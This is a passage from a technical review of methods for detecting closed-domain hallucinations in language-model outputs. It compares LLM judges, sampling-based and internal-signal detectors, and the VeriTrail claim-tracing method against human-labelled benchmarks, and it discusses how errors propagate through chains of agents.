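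The differences between the first four are too small to mean much with 108 outputs. All four gave exactly the same score as the human annotators about 70% of the time. The study used Kimi for its roughly 100,000 outputs because Claude would have cost too much. These results are only partly about closed-domain hallucination, since the scores also penalized missing facts and each source contained at most nine short statements.

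*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) is closer to the usual task. Two people each labeled a separate sample of about 100 claims as supported or unsupported. Gemini 3 Flash's labels matched the human labels on 90.2% of claims in the first sample and 95.0% in the second, and GPT-5.2's matched on 82.4% and 94.1%. In the second sample, Gemini missed none of the 46 unsupported claims and GPT-5.2 missed one. In the first, GPT-5.2 labeled 12 claims unsupported that the annotator had labeled supported, apparently because it was stricter about overstatement.

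Those figures probably overstate how many errors the judges would catch in practice. The researchers balanced both samples so that Gemini had labeled about half the claims unsupported. The errors a judge misses are all among the claims it labels supported. If Gemini labels most claims supported in ordinary use, the samples underrepresent those claims and therefore the errors it misses.

Published tests lag behind current models. Peisakhovsky and colleagues presented their work at a conference in July 2026, but all their judges date from 2024. The FaithJudge results above come from models released in 2024 and early 2025. Even Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol now have successors. Newer models may well do better, but measuring the improvement requires labeled outputs like the ones the judge will check.

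## Detection from the generating model's own signals

A model probably behaves differently when it copies a fact from the source than when it fills a gap by guessing or from memory. Some detectors look for this difference in the generating model itself instead of comparing the finished text with the source. Some of these detectors need only a few extra answers from the model, while others need full access to its internals. The most useful internals are the attention weights and the hidden states (the lists of numbers that represent each token inside each layer).

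| Signal | What the detector needs |
|---|---|
| Agreement between repeated answers | The original prompt and several new answers to it |
| Attention to the source | The weight each attention head puts on each earlier token |
| Use of the source versus memory | Hidden states from many layers, plus attention weights or a second run with other documents |
| Patterns in hidden states | Hidden states and labeled examples to train on |

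### Agreement between repeated samples

SelfCheckGPT (2023) works with any model that answers prompts. The user sends the same prompt several more times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary, and compares the new answers with the original. In one common version, an entailment model estimates how likely each new answer Sₙ is to contradict a sentence r of the original:

score(r) = (1/N) Σₙ P(Sₙ contradicts r)

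In the Goldsmith example, few of the new answers should include the invented recount, but most should include the 70% vote share, which is in the passage.

Semantic entropy sorts the sampled answers into groups with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other. If p(c) is the share of answers in group c, then

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Suppose we give a model the Goldsmith passage, ask how he won the primary, and sample ten answers. In five he took 70% of the vote, in three he won after a recount, and in two he ran unopposed. The entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or 1.03. Then we ask which election he will stand in, and all ten answers are 2016. The entropy is 0, which gives no sign of a hallucination, even though the year isn't in the passage.

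Samples differ only where the model gives more than one option a substantial probability. If training has made the wrong date "2016" nearly certain, almost every sample will contain it. The model may also link an ambiguous "he" to the wrong person each time, or answer "Why was there a recount?" as if there had been one when there wasn't. Drawing more samples won't reveal these errors.

Agreement can also be low when every output is faithful, since two summaries of a long article may pick different facts. Semantic entropy gives one score per question, so the correct answer about the 70% gets the same score of 1.03 as the invented recount.

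### Attention to the source

When a model writes a token, each of its attention heads spreads a total weight of 1 over the earlier tokens. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, measured how much of this weight goes to the source and how much to the text the model has just written. For each head,

lookback ratio = A(source) / (A(source) + A(new))

where A(source) is the average weight per source token and A(new) is the average weight per newly written token. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads, so each token gets 1,024 ratios. Lookback Lens averages them over a span of text, and a logistic regression turns the averages into a probability that the span is hallucinated.

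Because the formula averages attention per token, the ratio depends on the length of the source. A head that puts 60% of its attention on a 50-token source and 40% on ten new tokens has a ratio of 0.012 / (0.012 + 0.04), or 0.23. With the same split and a 500-token source, the ratio is 0.03. A classifier trained on short sources may therefore misclassify text generated from long ones.

A model can attend to the right passage and still not use it. In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) examined hallucinations by Llama-2-7B and found that attention had reached the relevant part of the source in 77.5% of cases. The figure is approximate because they used GPT-4o to identify the relevant part, but it suggests that the model often loses information after attending to it.

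Another problem is that heads in the same position have different functions in different models. In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) compared the lookback ratios of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on the same hallucinated token. Both models have 32 layers of 32 heads, but the correlation between their ratios at matching positions was only 0.04. Their detector, also called LEMON, gives the same score regardless of the order of heads within a layer, and depends less on the exact layer number. It also uses the probability the model gave each token. This design lets them train the detector on some models and apply it to another without new labels.

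### Use of the source versus use of memory

ReDeEP measures use of the source and use of memory separately. To measure use of the source, it takes the 10% of source tokens that an attention head attends to most, averages their final hidden states, and computes the cosine similarity between this average and the new token's hidden state. This score, E, is high when the new token resembles what the head was attending to.

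For memory, ReDeEP looks at the feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that seem to store much of what a model learned in training. A technique called the logit lens converts a hidden state from partway through the model into next-token probabilities. ReDeEP does this before and after each block and measures how far the two sets of probabilities diverge. This gives the memory score, P. The hallucination score for a token is

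H = α Σ P − β Σ E

where the sums run over selected blocks and heads. The score for a response is the average over its tokens. A faster version works on chunks of text instead of tokens.

In Llama-2-7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had a higher average E on faithful responses than on hallucinated ones. Sun and colleagues also added noise to the heads that tend to copy text, and amplified the feed-forward blocks most associated with hallucination. Both changes reduced the likelihood of faithful responses more than the same changes to neighboring heads and blocks did. This shows that these heads and blocks matter for writing faithful text, but not that they cause most hallucinations in ordinary use.

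The chosen heads and blocks also vary a lot. For Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, the token version used 30 feed-forward blocks on one dataset and a single block on another. The settings would probably be more stable if the explanation were simply that a few blocks add too much information from memory.

*LUMINA* avoids this selection. It runs the response through the model twice, once with the real documents and once with random ones, and measures how much the next-token probabilities change. It uses maximum mean discrepancy, which treats a shift between words with similar meanings as a small change. A small change overall suggests that the model wasn't relying on the documents.

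For memory, LUMINA measures how late in the model the prediction settles. Let pₗ be the probability that layer l gives to the model's final first choice, p the final probability of that choice, and Hₗ the entropy of layer l's prediction. Then

R = Σ l × (1 − min(pₗ/p, 1)) / Σ (l/Hₗ)

A high R means that the later layers were still changing the prediction, which LUMINA treats as a sign of heavier use of memory. The final score is half of R minus half of the source measure, averaged over the response. Bouke's training-free detector uses a simpler form of the same comparison.

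These methods should be better than repeated sampling at catching "2016". The year is about as likely with random documents as with the real ones, so they would tend to flag it however confident the model is. For the same reason, they could wrongly flag a supported fact that the model already knew. Sun and colleagues offer some evidence against this worry. On questions that Llama-2-7B could answer correctly without documents, its faithful answers still showed more use of the source and less use of memory than its hallucinations.

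### Classifiers on hidden states

Researchers can build a hidden-state classifier without a theory of how hallucinations arise. They run responses labeled as hallucinated or not through the model, save some of the hidden states, and train a small classifier to separate the two groups. SAPLMA (2023), a common baseline, uses the hidden state of a response's last token in one layer. Semantic entropy probes instead predict semantic entropy from hidden states, which avoids the extra computation of sampling.

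*The HalluRAG Dataset* (2024) applies the idea to single sentences in RAG answers. Its questions are about facts too recent for the generator to have learned, so a correct answer must come from the passage. This makes the cause of an error clearer, but it excludes most cases where the generator adds a true fact from memory, which are among the hardest for a closed-domain detector.

Newer methods label smaller units of text or combine signals in other ways. *CORTEX* (2026) compares internal representations to label individual tokens, and *SEReDeEP* (2025) combines ReDeEP's approach with semantic entropy. The probes by Rathmayr and colleagues also classify hidden states, but those of an observer model.

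### Scores against human labels

The best comparison uses RAGTruth's human labels. The table shows AUROC on whole responses, as reported in LUMINA. Each model scored only its own responses, about 450 per model.

| Method | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, 20 samples | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
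| LUMINA | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| SAPLMA (trained on labels) | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

Length-normalized entropy measures only the model's uncertainty, adjusted for answer length, yet it performs surprisingly close to the more elaborate methods. Sun and colleagues had reported a much larger gap, with an AUROC of 0.59 for this baseline. But they list identical scores for the two Llama-2 models on each of four baselines, including this one, which is probably a copying error.

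SelfCheckGPT did no better than chance on the two Llama-2 models. It did better on TRIVIA+, where Chen and colleagues ran it with three samples, using GPT-4-mini or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The AUROC was 0.73 and 0.80 on TRIVIA+, but below 0.59 for both models on RAGTruth's question-answering data. TRIVIA+ draws on datasets where many questions have one short answer, so differences between samples may be more meaningful there. The samples also apparently came from a different model than the one that wrote the response, so the test may have partly measured whether the two models agreed.

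None of this tests semantic entropy itself against human labels in the closed domain. The closest evidence is from Sun and colleagues, who report that semantic entropy probes reached an AUROC of 0.71 on RAGTruth responses from Llama-2-7B and 0.81 on those from Llama-2-13B.

Sun and colleagues also tested ReDeEP on Dolly, a smaller dataset of summaries, answers and extracted information. Three annotators labeled the new responses. The chunk version reached 0.79 for Llama-2-7B, 0.84 for Llama-2-13B and 0.74 for Llama-3-8B. SAPLMA ranged from 0.50 to 0.61 on the same data, so a classifier that does well on one dataset can do poorly on another.

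Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested attention-based detectors on models left out of the detectors' training. RAGTruth has human labels for three of the six models they used. This test scored individual tokens, so its results aren't comparable with those in the table above.

| Model left out of training | Lookback features | Token probability | LEMON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.488 | 0.578 | 0.749 |
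| Llama-2-13B | 0.539 | 0.523 | 0.755 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.495 | 0.676 | 0.685 |

The lookback features were nearly useless on an unfamiliar model. LEMON did much better on the Llama models, but on Mistral-7B it was barely better than using the probability the model had given each token.

Averaging a score over a whole response hides small errors, as it does with AlignScore. GPT-5 classified 50 hallucinations that LUMINA missed and attributed 64% of them to summaries that drew heavily on the source overall, so one wrong detail barely changed the score. It attributed another 16% to wrong human labels, along with 32% of 50 false alarms. These percentages depend on how accurately GPT-5 classified the errors, but *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* also reports many unlabeled hallucinations in RAGTruth.

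### ReDeEP on longer sources

Chen and colleagues ran ReDeEP on all 2,700 RAGTruth test responses and on the 645 test responses in TRIVIA+, which has longer sources. In these tests, the Llama-2 models also scored text that other models had generated.

| Test | Llama-2-7B: F1 | Llama-2-7B: AUROC | Llama-2-13B: F1 | Llama-2-13B: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, own responses | 0.717 | 0.747 | 0.731 | 0.798 |
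| RAGTruth, all responses | 0.630 | 0.737 | 0.612 | 0.727 |
| TRIVIA+, all responses | 0.535 | 0.593 | 0.531 | 0.600 |

The first drop in F1 is partly due to the base rate. About half of Llama-2-7B's responses contain a hallucination, compared with 35% of all RAGTruth responses. AUROC hardly changed for the 7B model but fell seven points for the 13B model.

The drop on TRIVIA+ is more serious. About 35% of its responses are also hallucinated, so flagging every response would give an F1 of 0.52. ReDeEP's F1 was only slightly higher. Judging by its published precision and recall, the 13B version flagged about 90% of responses.

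Some inputs were also too long for ReDeEP, which stores the full table of attention weights, whose size grows with the square of the text length. On a GPU with 95 GB of memory, ReDeEP couldn't process 14% of TRIVIA+ responses with the 7B model and 22% with the 13B model. Chen and colleagues gave these a default score of 0.5 and kept them in the results. If comparisons involving the default scores were no better than chance, AUROC on the remaining responses would be roughly 0.63 for the 7B model and 0.66 for the 13B model. Memory limits therefore explain only part of the drop. TRIVIA+ also differs in its subjects and generators, so it is hard to tell how much of the rest comes from source length.

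On the same 2,700 RAGTruth responses, LettuceDetect and the observer probes had AUROCs of at least 0.86, while ReDeEP reached at most 0.737. LettuceDetect and the probes learned from about 15,000 labeled RAGTruth responses, while ReDeEP used labels only to choose its settings. For someone with suitable labels, the generator's own signals are probably not the best place to start.

### Scores against machine-made labels

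The original Lookback Lens results look much stronger than those from LEMON, but GPT-4o labeled the hallucinated spans. Chuang and colleagues had Llama-2-7B write the labeled texts, which were 1,000 news summaries and answers to 2,655 questions. People checked 70 of the summaries and agreed with GPT-4o on 97% of them.

Chuang and colleagues' lookback-ratio classifier had an AUROC of 0.91 on questions and 0.89 on summaries when given the exact boundaries of each span. A real detector doesn't know these boundaries. With a sliding window of eight tokens, AUROC was 0.87 and 0.85 on the task used for training, but 0.66 after transfer to the other task. A hidden-state classifier scored higher on the training task, at 0.97 and 0.95, but below 0.60 on the other. Lookback ratios seem to transfer better between tasks than hidden states do, though neither transferred well without known span boundaries.

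LUMINA's best results are against HalluRAG's human-checked GPT-4o labels, with AUROCs of 0.92 for both Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B and 0.99 for Mistral-7B. The published precision and recall figures imply that each model had only 79 test answers, of which 20 were hallucinated for Llama-2-7B, 12 for Llama-2-13B and 10 for Mistral-7B.

Other tests assign labels by how the examples are constructed. *LatentAudit* (2026) creates hallucinated examples by replacing the retrieved passages with contradictory ones. This takes little effort, but replacing whole passages probably leaves a stronger signal than one wrong detail in an otherwise faithful answer. The early tests of semantic entropy used string matching to label an answer correct if it shared enough words with a reference answer, so their labels measure correctness rather than faithfulness.

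### When the signals are missing

Some commercial models hide their internals but return token probabilities, which are enough to compute the simplest uncertainty measures. Users can sample repeatedly from a model as long as the company still offers it and they have the original prompt.

With an open model, a user can often recover the signals later by running the same prompt and response through it again. This requires the exact version of the model and the full prompt, including any system instructions and retrieved passages. If someone has edited the response, or a program has rewritten it as separate claims, the recovered signals will be for text the model didn't generate.

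Another model can be used in place of the generator to compute these signals. LUMINA's tests included Qwen3-4B and a Llama 4 model, and both worked well at scoring RAGTruth responses from seven generators, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Such scores may be good enough for detection, but they reflect how the substitute model uses the source rather than what happened inside the generator, which is what these methods were originally meant to measure.

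### Low cost and early warning

Some of these methods need very little computation. LUMINA requires no training and only two passes over the text, and took 0.5 to 0.9 seconds per response on one H100 GPU. LEMON added 6–8% to the generation time of Llama-2-13B, although Bar-Shalom and colleagues measured this on a single example. Repeated sampling needs far more, since generating 20 extra answers takes about 20 times as much computation as generating the original.

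LEMON's other advantage is that it can score each token as the model writes it and stop the response when the risk gets too high, whereas a judge usually reads a finished response. Bar-Shalom and colleagues varied the stopping threshold and compared how much text reached the user with how much of it was hallucinated. LEMON gave a better trade-off than token probabilities in 17 of 18 combinations of model and task, though a Qwen model had supplied the labels for half of those combinations.

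A detector can also guide generation. Chuang and colleagues had Llama-2-7B generate eight continuations at a time, each eight tokens long, and kept the one that Lookback Lens scored as least likely to be hallucinated. The number of summaries that GPT-4o judged to be hallucinated fell from 510 to 414 out of 1,000. That leaves many errors, so a company running its own open model would still want a stronger detector to check the finished text.

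## Checking long sources and multi-step outputs

Detectors usually score lower when the source is long, but some of the drop has other causes. Chen and colleagues broke down the results on TRIVIA+ by source length. The table shows F1 on hallucinated answers.

| Detector | Under 1,000 characters | 1,000 to 5,000 | Over 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot judge | 0.712 | 0.722 | 0.621 |
| Few-shot judge | 0.711 | 0.732 | 0.594 |
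| Optimized judge | 0.701 | 0.725 | 0.535 |
| SelfCheckGPT (Claude) | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.508 |
| SelfCheckGPT (GPT-4-mini) | 0.700 | 0.632 | 0.506 |
| Fine-tuned detector | 0.725 | 0.702 | 0.504 |

The share of hallucinated answers also falls, from 40% for short sources to 28% for long ones, and a lower base rate reduces F1 even if the detector works just as well. The zero-shot judge's overall results imply that it caught about 82% of hallucinated answers and passed about 71% of the others. If both rates were the same at every length, its F1 would still fall from 0.73 on short sources to 0.64 on long ones. The actual drop was about the same size, so these results are not evidence that length hurt the judge.

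The same calculation predicts a nine-point drop in F1 for the fine-tuned detector, but its F1 fell by 22 points. Chen and colleagues had left the longest 16% of samples out of the detector's training data, which may explain part of the difference. The calculation is rough because the hallucination rates by length cover the whole dataset, while the F1 scores cover only the test answers.

"Long" in this table means anything over about 800 words. The books in FABLES+ average 118,000 tokens, and the news articles behind DiverseSumm+ total 1.19 million tokens. A source that long may not fit in one prompt, and if it does, the judge may miss the relevant passage.

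### Retrieving passages or reading everything

*LongNovel* (2026), a benchmark of summaries of novels, describes two common ways to check an output against a long text. One is to retrieve relevant passages first, and the other is to give a language model the text directly.

For retrieval, an embedding model turns the claim and each chunk of the source into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The system picks the k chunks closest to the claim and gives them to a judge. Metropolitansky and Larson tried values of k from 1 to 30 and got the best macro F1 with 15 on both of their datasets. For the books, 15 chunks come to about 30,000 tokens, or a quarter of an average book. For the news articles, they come to less than 1% of the collection.

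Retrieval works best when one passage contains all the evidence and uses wording similar to the claim's. If the claim is invented, retrieval finds no supporting passage, and the judge can't tell whether the source lacks the evidence or the search missed it.

Giving the whole source to a long-context model avoids a separate search, but the model still has to find the evidence in the text. It also has to reread the whole source for each claim, unless the system checks many claims at once or reuses earlier computation.

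Other methods fall between these two. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* describes a detector that divides the source into overlapping windows of consecutive sentences, checks each claim against every window, and then runs a global check. The overlap reduces the risk of separating a pronoun from the name it refers to.

*Fast and Faithful* (2026) instead extends a small trained detector so it can read a whole document. Its long-document test uses sources of 8,000 to 24,000 tokens. Errors were planted in half the responses and labels were assigned automatically, so the test doesn't measure how well the detector finds errors models make in ordinary use.

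### How VeriTrail traces a claim

VeriTrail works backward through a multi-step process, from the final output toward the source. Metropolitansky and Larson presented it in 2026 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. It needs a record of every intermediate output, arranged as a directed graph. Each node is a piece of text, and an arrow runs from each input of a step to that step's output. If a model summarizes five chunks in one step, the graph has six nodes, one for each chunk and one for the summary.

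The nodes that go directly into a node v are its source nodes, written src(v). The original texts have no source nodes. Each node has a stage number that gives its position in the process. In a hierarchical summary of a book, stage 1 contains the book's chunks, stage 2 contains summaries of those chunks, stage 3 contains summaries of groups of those summaries, and stage 4 is the final summary.

VeriTrail extracts claims from the final output with Claimify, then checks each one separately:

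1. **Split the claim.** Claimify's decomposition step breaks the claim into sub-claims, which guide the search for evidence.
2. **Select evidence.** The search starts with the texts that went directly into the final output. A program splits them into sentences and numbers each one. A language model returns the numbers of all sentences that strongly imply that the claim, or any sub-claim, is true or false. It also writes a summary of them.
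3. **Give a verdict.** If the model selected nothing, the verdict is Not Fully Supported. Otherwise a judge chooses between Fully Supported, Not Fully Supported and Inconclusive.
4. **Choose the next texts.** After a Fully Supported or Inconclusive verdict, VeriTrail moves to the source nodes of the texts that supplied evidence. After a Not Fully Supported verdict, it moves to the source nodes of every text it just checked, in case the evidence step missed something.
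5. **Repeat or stop.** The process stops when there is nothing new to check, or after q consecutive verdicts of Not Fully Supported.

The program discards any sentence number that doesn't exist, so the evidence trail can't contain invented quotes, but the model's summaries can still contain invented details. The judge reads these summaries when the evidence comes from an intermediate output, because a sentence such as "He served as its CEO" makes no sense alone. When the evidence comes from the original source, the judge reads the full chunk.

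The rule in step 4 can be written as

next = (⋃ src(n) − checked) ∪ R

The union runs over the texts chosen by the latest verdict, "checked" is everything VeriTrail has already examined, and R is the set of original source chunks that have supplied evidence. VeriTrail keeps R because a claim may combine facts from different depths of the graph. Suppose a source document says that a company wanted to expand into healthcare, and an intermediate output says it bought two startups. If VeriTrail dropped the document when it moved on to check the purchases, it would lose the evidence about the company's plan to expand.

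In a made-up example, a model summarizes a long report on the London election in stages, and the final summary says that Goldsmith won the primary after a recount. Group summary A combines the summaries of chunks 1 and 2, and group summary B covers the rest of the report.

| Round | Texts checked | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Group summaries A and B | A: "Goldsmith won the primary after a recount." | Fully Supported |
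| 2 | Summaries of chunks 1 and 2 | Summary 2: "Goldsmith won the online primary with 70% of the vote." | Not Fully Supported |
| 3 | Chunks 1 and 2 | Chunk 2: "He took 70% of the 9,227 votes in an online primary." | Not Fully Supported |

With q = 1, VeriTrail stops after round 2. With q = 2 or q = 3, it also runs round 3, and the final verdict is the same.

VeriTrail locates the error by finding the last round with a Fully Supported verdict and identifying the stage that produced the texts used as evidence in that round. In this example, the last such round is round 1, and its evidence came from group summary A, so the error entered at stage 3. If no text in the first q rounds supported the claim, VeriTrail attributes the error to the final output. If the claim received only Inconclusive verdicts, or a mix of Inconclusive and Not Fully Supported verdicts, VeriTrail can't identify the stage.

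For a supported claim, the same record shows how the information reached the final output. In a blog post, Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a claim that there have been legislative efforts in the US to address the high cost of diabetes supplies. A reader can trace this claim back through three intermediate texts to a quote about a North Carolina bill to cap insulin prices, then decide whether a single state's bill is enough to support such a broad claim.

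With a low q, VeriTrail can reach a verdict without checking the source. In another example from the post, an answer says that problems with repairing electric car batteries contribute to slow car sales in China. The text selected from the previous stage said only that they "may" contribute, and the stage before that connected battery problems to China's electric car market but not to slow sales. With q = 2, VeriTrail flagged the claim without checking any of the source articles. This is usually reasonable, since a claim with no basis in the intermediate outputs is suspicious. But the flag would be wrong if the model added something that is in the source but not in the intermediate outputs.

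### Scores against human labels

Metropolitansky and Larson tested VeriTrail on the summaries in FABLES+ and the GraphRAG answers in DiverseSumm+. An earlier section describes the human labels for both datasets. VeriTrail and the retrieval judge both used GPT-4o. In the table, "caught" means recall on unsupported claims, and all figures are percentages.

| Method | FABLES+: macro F1 | Balanced accuracy | Caught | DiverseSumm+: macro F1 | Balanced accuracy | Caught |
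|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, q = 1 | 74.0 | 84.6 | 86.5 | 76.6 | 83.0 | 89.8 |
| VeriTrail, q = 3 | 84.5 | 83.6 | 70.8 | 79.5 | 76.3 | 55.9 |
| Retrieval and judge | 69.6 | 76.5 | 69.8 | 75.1 | 74.0 | 57.5 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 62.2 | 69.0 | 60.4 | 72.1 | 69.4 | 43.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, whole source | 61.1 | 60.8 | 31.2 | 49.8 | 57.6 | 70.1 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, whole source | 60.7 | 58.2 | 17.7 | 62.9 | 61.5 | 29.1 |
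| AlignScore | 59.6 | 67.5 | 61.5 | 60.4 | 62.7 | 55.1 |
| INFUSE | 40.5 | 59.5 | 82.3 | 20.0 | 50.1 | 100.0 |

The lenient setting, q = 3, has the highest macro F1 on both datasets, but it finds about as many unsupported claims as retrieval does. Its advantage is that it raises fewer false alarms. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Dataset and method | Unsupported claims caught | False alarms |
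|---|---|---|
| FABLES+, VeriTrail, q = 3 | 68 of 96 | 22 |
| FABLES+, retrieval and judge | 67 of 96 | 102 |
| DiverseSumm+, VeriTrail, q = 3 | 71 of 127 | 13 |
| DiverseSumm+, retrieval and judge | 73 of 127 | 37 |

With q = 1, VeriTrail instead catches many more errors than retrieval. On FABLES+ it does so with about as many false alarms.

The long-context models made opposite errors. GPT-4.1 Mini accepted nearly every claim about the books, catching 17 of the 96 unsupported ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro flagged more than half of the supported claims about the news articles as unsupported. The news articles didn't all fit in GPT-4.1 Mini's prompt, so for each claim it received a random selection, usually about 80% of the text, which may have left out relevant evidence.

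These two models are now well out of date, and newer ones probably do much better with a whole book. *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models* (2025) gave models an entire book and a passage of literary criticism with a quotation removed, and asked them to supply the missing quotation. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 55.0% for a human expert on a subset of the examples. This task differs from checking a claim because every example has an answer in the book. Still, it's risky to assume that VeriTrail would beat a current model reading the full source. VeriTrail also ran on GPT-4o, while the long-context baselines used other models, so the gap between them in the table partly reflects the models and not only the methods.

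The results are similar when claims are ranked by a score. VeriTrail's best version ran the evidence step three times and kept only sentences that the model selected at least twice. On a subset of 415 claims from six books and seven news questions, it had an AUROC of 0.88 for the books and 0.87 for the news answers. Retrieval reached 0.81 and 0.76, Bespoke-MiniCheck 0.79 on both, and GPT-4.1 Mini 0.67 and 0.61. The comparison excludes the 10–11% of claims for which no sentence was selected often enough.

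### Which parts of the method help

Unlike the retrieval judge, VeriTrail traces claims through the intermediate outputs and uses a language model to select the evidence. To separate the effects of these two differences, Metropolitansky and Larson built a hybrid that traces claims but finds evidence by embedding search. The table shows results on the 415-claim subset, with k = 15 for both methods that use embeddings.

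| Method | FABLES+: macro F1 | Balanced accuracy | DiverseSumm+: macro F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, q = 1 | 69.2 | 80.5 | 81.2 | 85.8 |
| Hybrid: tracing with embedding search | 61.5 | 75.4 | 77.7 | 82.8 |
| Retrieval without tracing | 66.6 | 72.7 | 72.2 | 70.2 |

Having a language model select the evidence helped on both datasets, judging by balanced accuracy, which was higher for the hybrid than for plain retrieval. Metropolitansky and Larson instead conclude that tracing helped only on DiverseSumm+, because the hybrid had a lower macro F1 than plain retrieval on the books.

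The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of tracing from the effect of strictness. The hybrid flags a claim after one unsupported verdict, so a claim has to pass at every stage, while plain retrieval tests it only once. A hybrid with q = 3 would have been a useful comparison. The experiment also lacks a test in which a language model selects evidence directly from the source, without tracing. If that did as well as VeriTrail, people who only need a verdict could ignore the intermediate outputs.

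The judge's prompt affected scores about as much as the detection method did. VeriTrail's prompt requires the judge to clarify the claim, quote the relevant sentences and sort out conflicting evidence before answering. With a short true-or-false prompt, VeriTrail's macro F1 on the DiverseSumm+ subset fell from 81.0 to 70.4. Plain retrieval with the longer prompt and only five chunks scored 71.0.

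The best value of q is uncertain. Raising q from 1 to 3 increased macro F1 on all of DiverseSumm+ but reduced it from 80.7 to 76.9 on the subset. Raising q to 5 reduced the subset score further to 74.6, about the same as retrieval. More checking may not have helped on the subset because each extra round gives the judge another chance to accept an unsupported claim.

### What it costs to run

| Method | FABLES+, per claim | DiverseSumm+, per claim |
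|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, GPT-4o, q = 3 | $1.20 | $2.12 |
| VeriTrail, GPT-4o, q = 1 | $0.90 | $1.22 |
| VeriTrail, Gemini 2.5 Flash, q = 1 | $0.09 | $0.14 |
| Retrieval, GPT-4o, 15 chunks | $0.12 | $0.04 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, whole source | $0.38 | $3.37 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, whole source | $0.06 | $0.54 |

A book summary in FABLES+ has 33 claims on average, so checking a whole summary with GPT-4o and q = 3 costs about $40. For DiverseSumm+, the cost per claim is close to the $2.41 that Metropolitansky and Larson paid for human annotation. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash lowers the cost of checking a book summary to about $3, and Metropolitansky and Larson report that VeriTrail still beat the baselines with that model.

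VeriTrail would need far more computation if it processed every node in a graph. A DiverseSumm+ graph has about 114,000 nodes, but with q = 3 VeriTrail checked only 1% of them on average. It checked 47% of the nodes in the much smaller graphs for the books. Working backward helps because the texts near the end of a process are usually short, and VeriTrail has often ruled out most of the long source texts by the time it reaches them.

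### Where VeriTrail goes wrong

Metropolitansky and Larson reviewed 60 errors from each dataset, half of them missed hallucinations and half false alarms. They give examples but don't report how common each type of error was.

The judge missed some hallucinations because it made invalid inferences. One claim was that a character named Harry was another character's husband. The evidence showed only that she was eager to see him again, but the judge took this to imply that they were married. In other cases, the judge overlooked part of a claim. For example, it accepted that "NATO and its member states" had sent weapons to Ukraine, even though it had written in its reasoning that the evidence covered only the member states.

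The judge also used outside knowledge on the news articles. It accepted a claim that NVIDIA works with other "tech giants" because Oracle is generally considered one, though the evidence didn't say so.

False alarms had more varied causes. In one, the evidence step selected a sentence about falling Nike clothing sales "in a region" but missed the heading several lines earlier that named the region as North America, so the judge flagged a correct claim about North America. Larger prompts might keep headings and sentences together, but they also make the model more likely to miss a relevant sentence. When Metropolitansky and Larson varied the prompt size from 20 to 320 sentences, 40 worked best for the news articles and 160 for the books, though the differences for the books were too small to support a conclusion.

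A claim is harder to check when the evidence for it is spread across a whole book. VeriTrail flagged a claim that the novel *Weyward* tells the interconnected stories of three women. A human who has read the book knows the stories are connected, but no small set of sentences establishes it.

### How far to trust the error stage

VeriTrail traced the hallucinations it caught most often to the middle of the process. On FABLES+, it traced 47% to the summaries of groups of summaries, 32% to the final summary and 20% to the chunk summaries. On DiverseSumm+, it traced the largest share, 41%, to GraphRAG's "community reports", which summarize clusters of related people and things.

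Nobody has checked these attributions against human labels. Metropolitansky and Larson show that different versions of VeriTrail produce similar overall distributions, but two versions could do that while attributing the same unsupported claim to different stages. All the versions could also make the same mistake.

The percentages are also less precise than they look. The published interval for the 47% is 42% to 53%, but it pools results from 13 versions of VeriTrail that all checked the same six books, which contain only about 31 unsupported claims. With 31 independent claims, the interval would be about ±18 points.

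There also seems to be no independent replication of VeriTrail. Its results come from two datasets that its developers built, with outputs from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

### Errors that pass from agent to agent

Many newer multi-step processes are chains of agents, each working from the previous one's output. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) studied a chain of four GPT-4o-mini agents that analyze company accounts. The first extracts figures from company filings, the second calculates changes and ratios, the third writes a report, and the fourth reviews it. Only the first agent has access to the filings. They planted 346 wrong numbers in the first agent's output, then tried to detect them at each stage.

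| Output checked | GPT-4o judge | Number matcher |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted figures | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Written report | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewed report | 50.9% | 67.1% |

The judge is a poor stand-in for a closed-domain detector because it had no access to the filings and could only guess at errors from how implausible the numbers looked. The matcher is closer, because it compared numbers with reference values, but it could also consult the first agent's output from before the errors were planted. Some of the decline may also come from errors that disappeared before the final report. In a second experiment, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agents, only 60.7% of the planted errors were still in the final report when there was no checking.

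That second experiment compared a single check at the end with a check after each handoff. The end check left 58.4% of errors in the report, compared with 16.2% for the handoff checks. Singh and Pawar conclude that when to verify matters more than whether to verify. But their end check could only detect errors, while the handoff checks passed corrections to the next agent. The result is good evidence for correcting errors early, but it doesn't show that a final check against the source would fail to find them.

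The first handoff check alone caught 75.4% of the errors, and all three checks together caught 76.9%. Singh and Pawar's formula multiplies the miss rates of the three checks and predicts that 10.6% of errors will escape. The checks actually missed 23.1%, because the later ones mostly caught errors that the first had already caught.

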